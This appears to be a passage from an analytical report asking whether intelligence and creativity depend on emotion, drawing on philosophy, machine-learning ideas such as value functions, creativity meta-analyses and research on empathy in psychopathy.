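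Robots might be prone to emotion without being any more intelligent for it. Emotion could be a side effect of mechanisms that intelligence needs, just as false alarms are a side effect of making a smoke detector sensitive enough to catch every fire. Sloman makes the same objection to Damasio's argument from brain damage. The damage may impair both emotion and decision-making because they share a mechanism, not because good decisions require emotion.

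### Deciding what is relevant

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa proposed in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that emotion also helps limit which facts a person considers. A person knows an enormous number of facts, but only a few matter to any decision. It seems that one would have to retrieve and check each fact to find out whether it is relevant, and the checking would never end. Philosophers call this a version of the frame problem, a term they borrowed from AI. Majeed's *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?* recounts Daniel Dennett's story of a robot that faces a ticking bomb and wastes its time considering everything it knows.

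In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on emotion, de Sousa argues that emotions control what stands out. They set the terms of a decision and then bring to mind only a tiny share of the possible options and facts. A frightened person, for example, thinks about the exits and ignores the wallpaper. De Sousa compares this to perception, which is also unaffected by much of what a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal.

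Majeed thinks the comparison is only partly right. Emotions present things as good or bad, and that is enough to attract attention, whether or not the person's beliefs influence the emotion. Reacting without consulting beliefs saves time and effort, which is useful when there is a snake on the path. But Dennett's robot would need to use its beliefs, because it has to remember where the exits are.

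A more basic objection is that people may have to work out what is relevant before they feel an emotion. *Is There a Place for Emotions in Solutions to the Frame Problem?* argues that emotions depend on context, and that nothing that depends on context can do much to explain how people work out what is relevant. For example, someone who is alarmed by a ticking parcel in an airport but not in a clock shop has already taken the relevant facts into account.

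Engineers have run into this difficulty. Bartneck and colleagues discuss the OCC model, a standard way of giving artificial characters emotions, which sorts reactions into 22 categories. If a user gives a robot a bunch of bananas, the robot might show satisfaction at the gift, admiration for the giver, or pity because the giver now has fewer bananas. To choose sensibly, it needs information about its own goals, what the bananas mean to the user and how people normally behave. Developers have managed to supply this information only for very limited worlds. Emotion in these systems therefore depends on a good understanding of the situation, which is the reverse of what de Sousa's argument requires.

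De Sousa's defenders could reply that some triggers, such as a loud bang, need almost no interpretation, and that experience can add others. That would reduce the problem, but it makes emotion a set of inherited and learned shortcuts, and a machine could have different ones. Language models can pick out the relevant passages of a long document using what they learned from text. Anthropic's researchers found representations of emotion concepts in one of these models, so they are not a clear counterexample, but nobody has shown that the models need those representations for this task.

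### Choosing goals

Gros (2011) makes the bolder claim in *Emotional control* that emotional control may be necessary for any universal intelligence, biological or artificial. Unlike a chess program, whose designers set its goal, a universal intelligence has to decide for itself what to do next. Gros doubts that it could do this by calculating which action best serves one overall goal, because knowledge of the future, time and computing power will always be scarce compared with the size of the calculation. The agent therefore needs short-term goals and a quick way to select them. Someone playing chess normally tries to win, but a parent playing a young child may try to lose without making it obvious. Gros thinks emotion selects between such goals.

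Gros's account begins with chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, which spread through large areas of the brain. They change general settings, such as how easily brain cells respond and how fast the connections between them change. These settings vary more slowly than thoughts do, and they affect whether an animal concentrates on a task or is curious and easily distracted. He suggests that emotional settings also have preferred levels. An angry person tries to become less angry, so the anger supplies a goal.

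In *Robot Cognition Requires Thinking and Feeling*, the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa doubts that true intelligence can exist without emotion to help determine the personal significance of objects and actions. He makes an exception for the kind of intelligence needed to win at chess or Go.

Gros argues persuasively that an independent agent needs some way to divide its time. His evidence that this must be emotional comes from mammals, which are a small sample of the possible designs. Engineers who train neural networks often change the learning rate as training goes on. Like a mood, the learning rate changes slowly and has a general effect, but it follows a schedule and is not considered an emotion.

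The argument also depends on what intelligence includes. Gros accepts that a system could choose the right skill for each task people gave it, and that this would be enough for most practical uses. He calls such a system a "placebo" for the real problem because it would not generate its own goals. This report defines general intelligence as the ability to learn and solve problems, and it is not obvious that an agent must generate its own goals to do that.

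### Value functions and the cost of doing without them

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, connected these ideas to machine learning in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He recalled a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks, a story much like EVR's. Sutskever suggested that emotions modulate the human value function in a way that evolution built in.

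A value function estimates how well things are likely to turn out, before the final result is known. Sutskever explained its use in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from scores. In the simplest version, the system may take thousands of steps towards a solution and learn nothing until it gets a score at the end. With a value function, it can learn earlier. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Similarly, a system that spends a thousand steps on a line of proof and finds it unpromising can learn to avoid similar lines, even if it hasn't solved the problem.

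Sutskever thinks human emotions are fairly simple and that this makes them useful in a wide range of situations, including ones evolution never prepared people for. But emotions can also mislead people. For example, hunger, if it counts as an emotion, is a poor guide when food is abundant.

Later in the interview he conceded that although a value function makes learning more efficient, whatever it can do "you can do without, just more slowly". If emotion contributes to intelligence by improving a value function, then it helps an agent learn more efficiently but is not strictly necessary.

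Sutskever was talking about training, but the same trade-off exists in planning, where it is easy to calculate. Suppose a plan has five steps with ten options at each. There are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible sequences, and an agent without a value function has to check them all to be sure of finding the best. Another agent estimates the value of each option as it goes and keeps the best two continuations of each partial plan. It makes 10 estimates at the first step, 20 at the second (ten for each of the two options it kept), and then 40, 80 and 160, for a total of 310.

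At one evaluation per second, the costs compare as follows:

| Steps in the plan | Checking every sequence | Keeping the best two at every point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 evaluations, about 17 minutes | 70 evaluations, just over a minute |
| 5 | 100,000 evaluations, about 28 hours | 310 evaluations, about 5 minutes |
| 10 | 10 billion evaluations, about 317 years | 10,230 evaluations, under 3 hours |

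At this speed, an agent without a shortcut would be inconveniently slow at working out a three-step plan and would never finish a ten-step one. An agent with limited time therefore needs some shortcut, and in this practical sense the design arguments are right. But the calculation would be the same whether the estimates came from a gut feeling, a rule of thumb or a trained network.

The estimates also have to be accurate. If the best plan begins with an option that looks third best, as a sacrifice in chess often does, the agent with the shortcut will never find it. Even if the agent keeps the right option nine times out of ten at each step, it keeps the best five-step plan only about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). An emotional shortcut that suited life on the savannah might be even less reliable in a modern setting such as an investment bank.

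Some evidence suggests that borrowing from emotion improves machines. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey, describes a learning system that used emotional information in its memory. Its accuracy rose from 46.1 to 51.1 percent on one dataset and from 80.0 to 89.3 percent on another. Both datasets involve recognising emotions, however, so the gains are unsurprising and are weak evidence about intelligence in general. The survey also describes a robot assembly task in which people preferred a robot that apologised and gave emotional feedback to a neutral one, but the task took significantly longer with the emotional robot.

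### Would a chess program's score count as an emotion?

A chess program rejects losing moves by scoring each position. Damasio's somatic markers serve much the same function, and if emotion is defined broadly enough to cover both, the claim that intelligent agents need emotion is true but nearly empty. Sloman objects more generally that people who argue that intelligence needs emotion are sometimes defending only the truism that an agent needs motives to act and preferences to choose. He thinks the claim is false if "emotion" means a state in which one process disrupts another, because such states often interfere with sensible decisions.

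Adolphs's list of features, which includes persistence and a variety of triggers, gives a definition between these extremes. The chess score comes in degrees and steers the program towards some moves and away from others, but its only kind of trigger is a board position. EPAM's interrupt was also too specialised to qualify. Gros's slow, general settings fit the list much better, so his theory is the most promising basis for an interesting claim about functional emotion.

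Even so, it is not clear why every intelligent agent would need such states. An agent with enough computing power could do without a lasting mood by reassessing its whole situation at each moment and consulting a record of the past. This might be very wasteful, so natural selection would tend to work against it, and engineers may have good reason to avoid it too. But the design arguments give no reason to think it impossible. They support the view that functional emotion, in Adolphs's sense, is a good solution for agents with limited resources, but not that it is the only one.

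### Does the signal have to be felt?

These arguments do not reach felt emotion at all. Simon and Gros both leave conscious experience aside, and Sloman thinks that feeling an emotion requires extra mechanisms with which an agent monitors itself. A further argument would have to show that the work cannot go on without the feeling. There are four positions that one could take on this:

1. Feeling does none of the work and merely accompanies the processes that do.
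2. Feeling does some of the work in humans, but something else could do it in a machine.
3. Any system that does the work will have the feeling as well.
4. The work requires feeling, and machines cannot feel.

Only the fourth view makes a lack of feeling an obstacle to machine intelligence. If the third is right, any agent that did the work of emotion would also feel emotion, but that would not stop anyone from building one. The fourth is difficult to defend because machines already do several jobs that people credit to emotion, such as directing attention and discarding options. Its defenders have to name a part of the work that machines still can't do and explain why it requires feeling.

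Some philosophers deny that emotion requires feeling. Vaidya (2025), in *Can Machines Have Emotions*, argues that a machine with artificial general intelligence could be angry because it could make the judgements that anger consists of. He argues that emotion requires no particular feeling or bodily state, partly because people can regulate their emotions. Presumably someone who has learned to stay calm can still be angry about an injustice. Critics will answer that calmly judging something unjust is not the same as being angry about it. The machine could act on that judgement whether or not it counts as anger.

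The best case for feeling starts from the needs of a living body. SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) describes a proposal by Damasio and the neuroscientist Kingston Man. They begin with homeostasis, the process by which living things keep conditions such as temperature within the narrow range they need to survive. Because a body can fail, some things are good for it and others bad. Man and Damasio argue that today's robots do not represent their own internal condition in a way that would let them experience it. They propose building machines that regulate themselves as living things do and have an "artificial equivalent of feeling". This could answer Pessoa's worry about personal significance, since events would matter to such a machine's survival.

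But regulation alone does not establish feeling, since a thermostat regulates temperature without feeling anything. In *The Hidden Spring* (2021), the neuropsychologist Mark Solms tries to connect the two. Bodily needs differ in kind, and no amount of food makes up for a lack of water, so an animal can't combine its needs into a single score. It has to track them separately and decide which to meet first, often in situations for which it has no ready response. Solms thinks feeling makes this possible. Hunger and thirst feel different, so the animal can tell them apart, and when it tries something new, it can use feeling better or worse to judge whether the attempt is working.

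This is a serious argument about why animals might have evolved feelings, but Simon had already described another way to keep needs apart. In his scheme, hunger and thirst each build up with time and interrupt other activity at their own thresholds. The scheme doesn't require adding the two together or feeling either one. Solms could object that fixed thresholds would fail in unfamiliar circumstances, but a machine might learn to adjust them. A defender of feeling would then have to explain why the adjustment needed conscious experience. An experiment is unlikely to settle the matter soon, because there is no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything.

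Bodies may also matter more for some emotions than for others. Sloman thinks that human nausea would require a similar physiology or a simulation of one, but that a "pretty well disembodied intelligence" could be excited about a mathematical discovery and disappointed when it failed. If Man, Damasio and Solms are right, engineers should try to build machines that feel, a possibility all three take seriously.

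### Other people

None of these arguments concerns empathy. An agent could have interrupts, moods, an excellent value function and even feelings about its own survival, yet be indifferent to whether anyone else survives. Simon comes closest when he explains why people are so emotional around others. Other people are the most active and unpredictable part of a person's surroundings, so they cause many interruptions. As people get better at predicting one another, they interrupt each other less. Simon gives the example of a salesman who finds customers less stressful as he gains experience and learns to foresee how they will respond. In this theory, understanding other people is useful partly because it reduces the need to react to them emotionally.

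## Does creative thinking depend on emotion or empathy?

A songwriter in a cheerful mood may have more ideas, enjoy the work enough to keep at it, and feel that one line is better than another. The songwriter may also guess what listeners will like, and may be writing about a broken heart. Emotion plays a different role in each case, and psychologists have mostly studied these roles separately. Several of the effects are real, but most are modest. Some philosophers and writers go further and claim that nothing counts as creative unless its maker cares about it or is curious, which no experiment could test.

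### Mood and the search for ideas

Some of the best-known experiments on mood use Duncker's candle problem. People get a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and have to fix the candle to the wall so it won't drip wax on the floor. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it, but most people see the box only as something that holds tacks. In *Positive Affect and Creative Problem Solving* (1981), the psychologists Alice Isen and Gary Nowicki found that people who were shown a funny film beforehand solved the problem more often than those who were shown a control film or no film. The usual explanation is that a good mood brings a wider range of thoughts to mind, including less obvious uses for a box.

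Another group in the same experiment saw the objects arranged to make the solution easier to notice, which psychologists usually do by taking the tacks out of the box. That group also did better than the controls, so rearranging the objects can substitute for a good mood on this problem, though a good mood might also help with many others.

*A meta-analysis of 25 years of mood-creativity research* (Baas, De Dreu and Nijstad, 2008) combined 102 results. People in a good mood were more creative than people in a neutral one (*r* = 0.15, or Hedges' *g* of about 0.3). An effect of that size would put about 62 percent of the good-mood group above the neutral group's average. Bad moods made no reliable difference (*r* = −0.03), and good moods were not reliably better than bad ones (*r* = 0.04). These averages include moods with different effects. Happiness, an energetic mood, helped more than relaxation,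 while fear and anxiety were associated with less flexible thinking.

The same three researchers proposed an explanation in *Hedonic tone and activation in the mood-creativity link* (2008). People can reach new ideas through flexibility, by jumping between categories, as when they suggest using a brick as a doorstop or a drum. They can also do it through persistence, by working through one category in depth, such as everything a person could build out of bricks. In this model, energetic moods help creativity, the pleasant ones mainly by making people flexible and the unpleasant ones mainly by making them persist.

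The evidence on unpleasant moods is mixed. Under the model, fear should help creativity because it is energetic, but in the meta-analysis it did not. Anger fits the model better. *The relationship between anger and creative performance* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 results from 2,413 people and found a correlation of *r* = 0.18 between the two. The link was stronger for malevolent creativity, thinking of original ways to do harm, so an emotion can help people be creative without making them kinder.

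In *Emotion Induction Modulates Neural Dynamics Related to the Originality of Ideational Creativity*, people had more original ideas after researchers made them happy or sad than when they were in a neutral mood. Sadness would be expected to have little effect, since it is a low-energy mood. In *Mood and Risk-Taking as Momentum for Creativity*, however, mood had no significant effect. The choice of task may partly explain the difference. According to *The Effect of Sadness on Visual Artistic Creativity in Non-Artists*, divergent-thinking tests mostly measure how many ideas people have, and bad moods may help more with finished works such as paintings.

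Methods other than improving people's mood can also make them more creative. Haase, Hanel and Gronau (2022), in *Creativity Enhancement Methods for Adults*, combined 84 studies of such methods and found an average improvement of *g* = 0.53, and 0.66 for complex training courses. The methods vary too much for an exact comparison with the mood experiments, but a good mood is probably not the most effective way to increase creativity.

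The neutral groups in mood experiments were ordinary people who hadn't just watched a comedy, so the results cannot show how many ideas someone with no emotion would have.

### Interest in the work

Emotion may have more effect on whether people try to create anything. In *Positive and negative affect facilitate creativity motivation*, about 650 people answered a questionnaire about their motivation to create before and after researchers tried to put some of them in a good or bad mood. Motivation rose in both mood groups, although the rise in the bad-mood group was only just statistically significant.

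The psychologist Teresa Amabile has studied a more lasting motive, intrinsic motivation, which is interest in the work itself and enjoyment in doing it. Grant and Berry (2011) summarise her experiments and others in *The Necessity of Others Is the Mother of Invention*. In 1979 Amabile had female college students make collages, and led some to expect their work to be evaluated. The students who did not expect this reported more intrinsic motivation, and artists judged their collages more creative.

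In 1985 she asked young creative writers to write two poems. Before the second, some of them thought about external reasons for writing, and poets then rated their work lower for creativity. Others thought about reasons to do with the writing itself, but their poems were no more creative than those of writers who had considered no reasons.

Perhaps pressure harms creative writing and love of the work adds little, in which case a mind indifferent to praise and money might write just as well without loving to write. But the participants already thought of themselves as creative writers, so the comparison group was probably interested in writing to begin with, and reminding writers of that interest may have added nothing.

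It is also uncertain whether enjoyment causes creativity or results from it. In a 1986 experiment by Amabile and two colleagues, students who made more creative collages enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied, but did not report more interest or motivation. They may have enjoyed the task more because their collages turned out well. In workplace studies, interested employees get higher creativity ratings in some samples but not in others.

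Amabile has suggested that people may need intrinsic motivation mainly in the early stages of a project, which largely determine how novel the result will be, and that other motives can be enough for the rest. This is plausible for humans, who tend to give up on dull tasks that bring no immediate reward, but a program can keep exploring because its designers built it to. If interest is necessary for creativity, it is necessary because it sustains exploration, and that requires a functional emotion at most.

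### The feeling that an idea is promising

Having many ideas is of little use to someone who can't tell which ones are worth pursuing. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that this took feeling, even in mathematics. In *Science and Method* (1908), he recalled stepping onto an omnibus and suddenly realising that the transformations he had been using in one problem were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. He supposed that the unconscious mind forms a huge number of combinations of ideas, nearly all useless. In his view, the few that reach consciousness are those that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty, and these tend to be the useful ones. He concluded that a person without this sense would never be a real creator in mathematics. Damasio quotes him in *Descartes' Error*, and the sense of beauty resembles a somatic marker that attracts instead of warning.

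This is a claim of necessity, but Poincaré based it on introspection. He also admitted that sudden ideas sometimes turn out to be false, and noticed that the false ones would usually have been elegant if true. The feeling apparently responds to elegance, which is a good but imperfect guide to truth.

Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe tested a related feeling in *Intuition in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (1987) by asking people every 15 seconds how close they felt to solving a problem. In algebra problems, the ratings rose gradually. In insight problems, which people tend to solve all at once, the ratings stayed fairly flat until the answer came. Poincaré could reply that he was describing how people recognise a good idea, not how they find it, but that would leave feeling a smaller role in the search.

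A learned value function could also pick out the promising steps in a proof. Poincaré's conclusion would apply to every mind only if good mathematics had some quality that can't be detected without a felt sense of beauty.

### Thinking about the people an idea is for

A creative idea also has to be effective, which often means useful to someone else. Grant and Berry expected people to be most creative when they are interested in their work and also think about others, because interest draws them to new ideas and thinking about others directs them to useful ones. They first surveyed 90 security officers at an American military base and asked their supervisors nine months later how creative the officers had been. Officers who enjoyed their work got higher ratings only if they also wanted to help others.

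The second study, of 111 employees at a water treatment plant, also measured perspective-taking, which means trying to see things as other people do. Employees rated themselves on statements such as "At work, I often imagine how other people are feeling". On its own, perspective-taking had almost no relation to how creative their supervisors considered them (*r* = 0.02). But interest in the work was associated with higher creativity among employees who often took other people's perspectives, but not among those who seldom did.

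The third study was an experiment in which 100 students suggested ways for a local band to make more money. Some of them learned that the band's CD sales had fallen by 92 percent and that its members were struggling to support their families. Others learned that the members had successful careers and played as a hobby. Grant and Berry also varied the students' interest. Everyone chose a study described as fun, but half then heard that it was full and that they would have to do a boring one, which was in fact the same task. Two judges who knew the music industry rated the ideas from 1 to 7 without knowing anything about the students. The average ratings were:

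| | Band in need | Band not in need |
|---|---|---|
| Task chosen and described as interesting | 4.96 | 3.81 |
| Task imposed and described as boring | 4.11 | 4.04 |

The band's need raised the average by more than a point, or about one standard deviation, when the task seemed interesting, but made almost no difference when it seemed boring.

It is less clear why the story about the band worked. It may have made students feel sympathy, think harder about what the band wanted, or simply take the task more seriously. Perspective-taking helped explain the result statistically, but Grant and Berry did not vary it directly. They measured it by asking students how hard they had tried to see the band's point of view, and someone can try hard and still be wrong. Students who had little reason to feel sorry for the band still had ideas that averaged close to 4, defined on the scale as "somewhat creative".

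Attention to other people can also reduce creativity. Grant and Berry cite research by Goncalo and Staw in which groups with collectivist values were less creative, perhaps because people who want to preserve harmony keep odd ideas to themselves. Wanting to help someone is different from wanting to fit in, although both involve caring about others.

### Emotion as material

In the arts, emotion can be the subject of the work as well as an influence on it. The psychologist James Averill argued that emotions can themselves be creative. He defined emotional creativity as the ability to have emotions that are original, fitting and authentic, such as a way of grieving that is neither gloom nor denial. Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Are Emotionally Intelligent People More Creative?*, describe a study by Ivcevic, Brackett and Mayer in which emotional creativity was associated with higher creativity,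 both in self-reports and in performance, but emotional intelligence was not.

A being without felt emotion could not be emotionally creative, by definition. It could still write about emotion, since authors regularly describe experiences they have never had, such as dying. In *Paradox of the Actor*, the eighteenth-century philosopher Denis Diderot argued that great actors feel none of the passions they portray. He thought they study how passion looks and sounds and reproduce it, which is why they can be as good on the tenth night as on the first. Many actors disagree and draw on their own memories when they perform. Even if Diderot was right, his actors had felt emotions such as grief and jealousy offstage, so their performances don't show how someone who had never felt emotion would perform.

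### Are emotionally intelligent people more creative?

If emotional understanding generally helped people to be creative, those who had more of it should do better. Xu and colleagues pooled 96 correlations from 75 studies with 18,130 participants, and the overall correlation between emotional intelligence and creativity was 0.32. That is higher than the 0.25 that Gerwig and colleagues found between intelligence and divergent thinking. But the figure depends heavily on how researchers measured the two things:

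| Measure | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| **Emotional intelligence** | |
| Self-report questionnaires | 0.35 |
| Scored tests | 0.08 |
| **Creativity** | |
| Scales of creative behaviour | 0.38 |
| Questionnaires about creative personality | 0.33 |
| Remote associates (finding a word that links three others) | 0.11 |
| Divergent-thinking tests | 0.07 |
| Creative products, such as stories and cartoons | 0.03 |

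The correlations for scored tests of emotional intelligence, creative products, and remote associates were not significantly different from zero, though the one for remote associates was based on only two results.

Questionnaires on emotional intelligence and creativity can produce a correlation because the same person fills in both. Someone with a high opinion of themselves will tend to agree that they read people well and that they are full of ideas. If this confidence accounts for 35 percent of the variation in scores on each questionnaire, and the remaining variation on one is unrelated to that on the other, the scores will correlate at 0.35. This is the figure found for self-reported emotional intelligence, and it would arise even if emotional skill and creativity were unrelated.

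Nobody knows how much of the real correlation arises in this way, but other research shows the same pattern. Haase and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which people's confidence in their own creativity correlated at 0.53 with self-rated creativity, but only at 0.23 with divergent-thinking tests and 0.19 with figural tasks, which use pictures instead of words.

The scored tests could be missing the contribution of understanding people. Listing uses for a brick takes no insight into others, so people with that insight would have no advantage on such a test. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the correlation was lowest for stories and cartoons, where understanding people should help. A questionnaire about behaviour might also capture what people do over years, which a short test cannot, and some of the studies asked supervisors instead of the employees themselves.

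The psychologists John Mayer, Richard Roberts and Sigal Barsade did not expect emotional intelligence and creativity to be linked. According to Xu and colleagues, the three reasoned that emotional intelligence means reaching the conventional answer in an emotional situation, while creativity means departing from convention. A person with a brilliant and unusual way of calming an angry customer might lose marks on a test of emotional intelligence.

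The correlation was much higher in East Asian samples (0.48) than in Western European and American ones (0.17). Culture may matter, but researchers in different regions also tended to use different measures, so the gap may partly be another effect of the questionnaires used.

### Novelists, designers and mathematicians

An average over every kind of creative work could hide a large effect in one field. Tu, Guo and colleagues address this problem in *The Relationship between Emotional Intelligence and Domain-Specific and Domain-General Creativity* using the Amusement Park Theory. According to this theory, creativity has some general requirements and others that are specific to particular fields, just as every visitor to an amusement park needs a ticket but only some rides have a minimum height.

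Writing most novels takes a good deal of emotional understanding, because the novelist has to make characters behave believably and foresee roughly how readers will react to them. It doesn't have to take affective empathy, since a writer can know that a scene will make readers cry without being close to tears. A detective story that depends on an ingenious puzzle may need less understanding of people than a family saga does.

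A designer has to know what people need and what will annoy them. Grant and Berry cite studies of product development in which teams that took the perspectives of customers and colleagues were better at turning new ideas into useful products. They also cite older research on architects who were so absorbed in the novelty of their designs that they neglected usefulness. But a designer can also find out what users need without imagining how they feel, for example by giving 20 people a prototype and watching where they get stuck. After enough of these tests, even an unsympathetic designer can predict what makes users angry, which is a narrow kind of emotional understanding.

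A mathematician needs the least emotional understanding, because the validity of a proof doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it. Knowing what excites colleagues can help in choosing a problem and explaining the solution, but that may matter more for the mathematician's reputation than for the discovery. Grant and Berry leave open whether their results extend to the sciences, literature and the arts, where usefulness may not be the right standard.

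Personality research also points to a difference between fields. In a 2016 study of four samples totaling 1,035 people, Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues separated two traits that psychologists often combine. Openness (engagement with beauty, fantasy and feelings) predicted creative achievement in the arts, while intellect (engagement with abstract ideas) predicted it in the sciences. Emotion does seem to matter more to artists, but people can be fascinated by their own feelings without taking much interest in anyone else's.

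Creative people are not unusually warm, either. Gregory Feist's 1998 meta-analysis of personality in art and science describes them as open to experience, self-confident and ambitious, but also more hostile and impulsive than others. A hostile person can still understand people well, so this is better evidence against a need for kindness than against a need for emotional understanding. People with psychopathy, autism or alexithymia (difficulty identifying one's own feelings) provide a more direct test.

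### Does the maker have to care?

Grant and Berry's judges rated ideas without knowing who had them or why. Psychologists often work like this, assuming that people can recognise creativity in the product. This practice fits fairly well with the philosopher Margaret Boden's definition in *The Creative Mind* (2004), which requires an idea or object to be "new, surprising and valuable". Surprise may be an emotion, but an idea can surprise people even if its maker felt nothing.

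Judging creativity by the product alone gives odd results. Natural selection produced wings and eyes, which were new and very effective, but many people would hesitate to call the process creative. A tin of paint that fell off a shelf might leave a beautiful pattern by luck. Berys Gaut deals with such cases in *The Philosophy of Creativity* (2010) by requiring "flair", which means that the maker has to act with a purpose, have some understanding of the task, and use judgement in carrying it out and evaluating it. This excludes the paint without mentioning feelings. Someone who thinks that evaluation has to be felt, as Poincaré did, will find emotion in Gaut's definition, but the definition itself doesn't make that claim.

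In *What is Creativity?*, Lindsay Brainard also looks at the process and argues that creativity is a kind of successful exploration that doesn't follow a formula and that only agents can do. In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Brainard adds that the agent must be curious, meaning motivated to pursue "epistemic goods" such as knowledge, and argues that current AI models aren't curious.

Whether this makes emotion necessary depends on what curiosity is. *A shared novelty-seeking basis for creativity and curiosity* quotes the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who defined it in 1966 as a "condition of discomfort due to an inadequacy of information". If Berlyne is right, Brainard's account makes felt emotion necessary by definition. Other researchers define curiosity as exploration aimed at gaining new information, which could happen without discomfort. But a lasting drive to explore that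 many different things can set off, and that can take priority over other goals, would have several of the features on Adolphs's list. Brainard's account may therefore require a functional emotion, even if not a felt one.

The requirement of curiosity is itself open to challenge. A composer might write a superb advertising jingle only to pay the rent, with no wish to learn anything from it. Brainard could reply that the composer must at least have wondered which melodies would work. But if that is enough, curiosity amounts to little more than trying things out and checking the results, which makes it much easier for a machine to be curious. Gabora, Ganesh and Bashmakova (2024), in *Ignoring the role of reiterative processing and worldview transformation leads to exaggeration*, argue that an emphasis on curiosity neglects the repeated reworking of an idea and how this changes the creator's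 view of the world. For example, a novelist on a fourteenth draft may be tired of the subject but still be doing the most creative part of the work.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang makes a narrower claim, about art. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (The New Yorker, August 2024), he describes art as the result of many choices. Writing a ten-thousand-word story takes roughly ten thousand choices, while typing a hundred-word prompt into an AI program takes only about a hundred. He adds that the small choices made along the way matter as much as the few large ones made at the start.

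A tax manual contains more choices than a haiku, so the number of choices can't be what separates art from everything else, and making choices doesn't require feeling. Chiang's argument depends more on his later claim that language requires an intention to communicate and that a chatbot, which feels and wants nothing, has no such intention. The journalist Matteo Wong replied in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* (2024) that AI art is real but not revolutionary. Another reply, *AI can't make art, only you can*, agrees with Chiang's conclusion but holds that the choices are irrelevant because only humans can give a work meaning. That makes the conclusion true by definition, and it would exclude even a machine that felt as deeply as any human.

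An intention to communicate is a more interesting requirement, but it is not obviously an emotional one. A speechwriter can intend to move an audience to tears on behalf of a politician whom the speechwriter despises. For Chiang's argument to make emotion necessary, it would have to be impossible to intend anything without feeling something. The accounts compare as follows:

| Account | What it requires besides novelty and value | When emotion would be necessary by definition |
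|---|---|---|
| Boden | Surprise | Never, as far as the maker is concerned |
| Gaut | Purpose, understanding, judgement and evaluation | If evaluating something means having a feeling about it |
| Brainard | An agent who explores out of curiosity | If curiosity is a feeling or counts as a functional emotion |
| Ted Chiang (art only) | Many choices and an intention to communicate | If intending something requires feeling |

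One good argument for including caring in the definition of creativity is that the value of some works depends on what their makers felt. A beautifully written letter of condolence is worth less to a widow who learns that the sender felt nothing, even though the words are the same. If value is part of creativity, then the maker's feelings are part of the creativity of such works. But the letter loses value because its purpose was to express sympathy that the sender did not have. A sound bridge or a valid proof is worth just as much if its maker did not care.

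## Do people with psychopathy lack emotional understanding?

People who score high on measures of psychopathy report less feeling for others on average, but the difference is modest, and their understanding of emotion is close to normal. This doesn't fit the popular idea of a psychopath as someone who can predict everyone's feelings but shares none of them. If that idea were accurate, prisons would hold thousands of people who understand emotion without feeling it, and researchers could test what else those people can do. One large review even casts doubt on whether the best-known measure of psychopathy identifies people with low empathy at all.

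### From Cleckley's patients to Hare's checklist

The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley popularised the idea in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), which drew on work in psychiatric hospitals. According to *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022), Cleckley described psychopaths as dishonest, self-centred and remorseless, but also charming, intelligent and free of nervousness. He also compared them to colour-blind people. He wrote that the psychopath can "repeat the words and say glibly that he understands" but cannot see that other people are moved (quoted in Larsen, 2022, *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*). On this account, psychopaths would lack emotional understanding as well as feeling.

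The psychologist Robert Hare turned such descriptions into a test, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), published in 1991. A trained rater interviews the person, reads their institutional records, and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2. Researchers usually count a total of at least 25 or 30 as psychopathy. Eight items, known as Factor 1, concern personality traits such as manipulativeness and shallow emotion. Ten more, known as Factor 2, concern an impulsive and antisocial way of life, and the other two belong to neither factor.

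Only one item is about being callous or lacking empathy, so someone could score zero on it and still reach 38. Someone with 6 of the 16 points on Factor 1 could reach 30 with full marks on everything else. Real cases are less extreme, but they vary a good deal. In *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026) studied 178 prisoners who scored 30 or more, and the prisoners' Factor 1 scores ranged from 8 to 16.

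The PCL-R takes a long time and depends on records that most people outside prisons and secure hospitals don't have, so researchers who study students or the general public use questionnaires in which people rate themselves. Some of these follow Hare's checklist closely, while others also measure boldness, a mixture of social confidence and resilience that may be an advantage in life. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* reports that total scores on questionnaires and on Hare's checklists correlate at about 0.29 to 0.44. For the personality traits of Factor 1, some studies have found that the two methods share less than 3 percent of their variance. Students who rate themselves as callous on a questionnaire may therefore differ from prisoners rated as callous on a checklist.

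"Sociopathy" is an even looser term. Some writers use it to mean psychopathy, and others keep it for people whose antisocial behaviour they blame on upbringing. It has no agreed test, so any estimate of how much empathy sociopaths have depends on who is counted as one. The official psychiatric diagnosis is antisocial personality disorder, which is based largely on a history of behaviour such as deceit, aggression and law-breaking. *Executive functions in psychopathy* notes that most people diagnosed with psychopathy also meet the criteria for this disorder, but that the reverse isn't true.

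### How large is the deficit?

Campos and colleagues combined 477 records covering 142,692 people. Groups high in psychopathy scored lower on affective empathy (Hedges' *g* = −0.40) and, by a smaller margin, on cognitive empathy (*g* = −0.22). These differences are far too small to amount to an absence of either. If scores follow a bell curve, about a third of the high-psychopathy group would have more affective empathy than the average person in the comparison group, and about two-fifths would have more cognitive empathy.

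Groups with a history of antisocial behaviour showed the opposite pattern, with a larger deficit in cognitive empathy (*g* = −0.43) than in affective empathy (*g* = −0.11). Trouble understanding other people may therefore be more closely linked to antisocial behaviour in general than to psychopathy.

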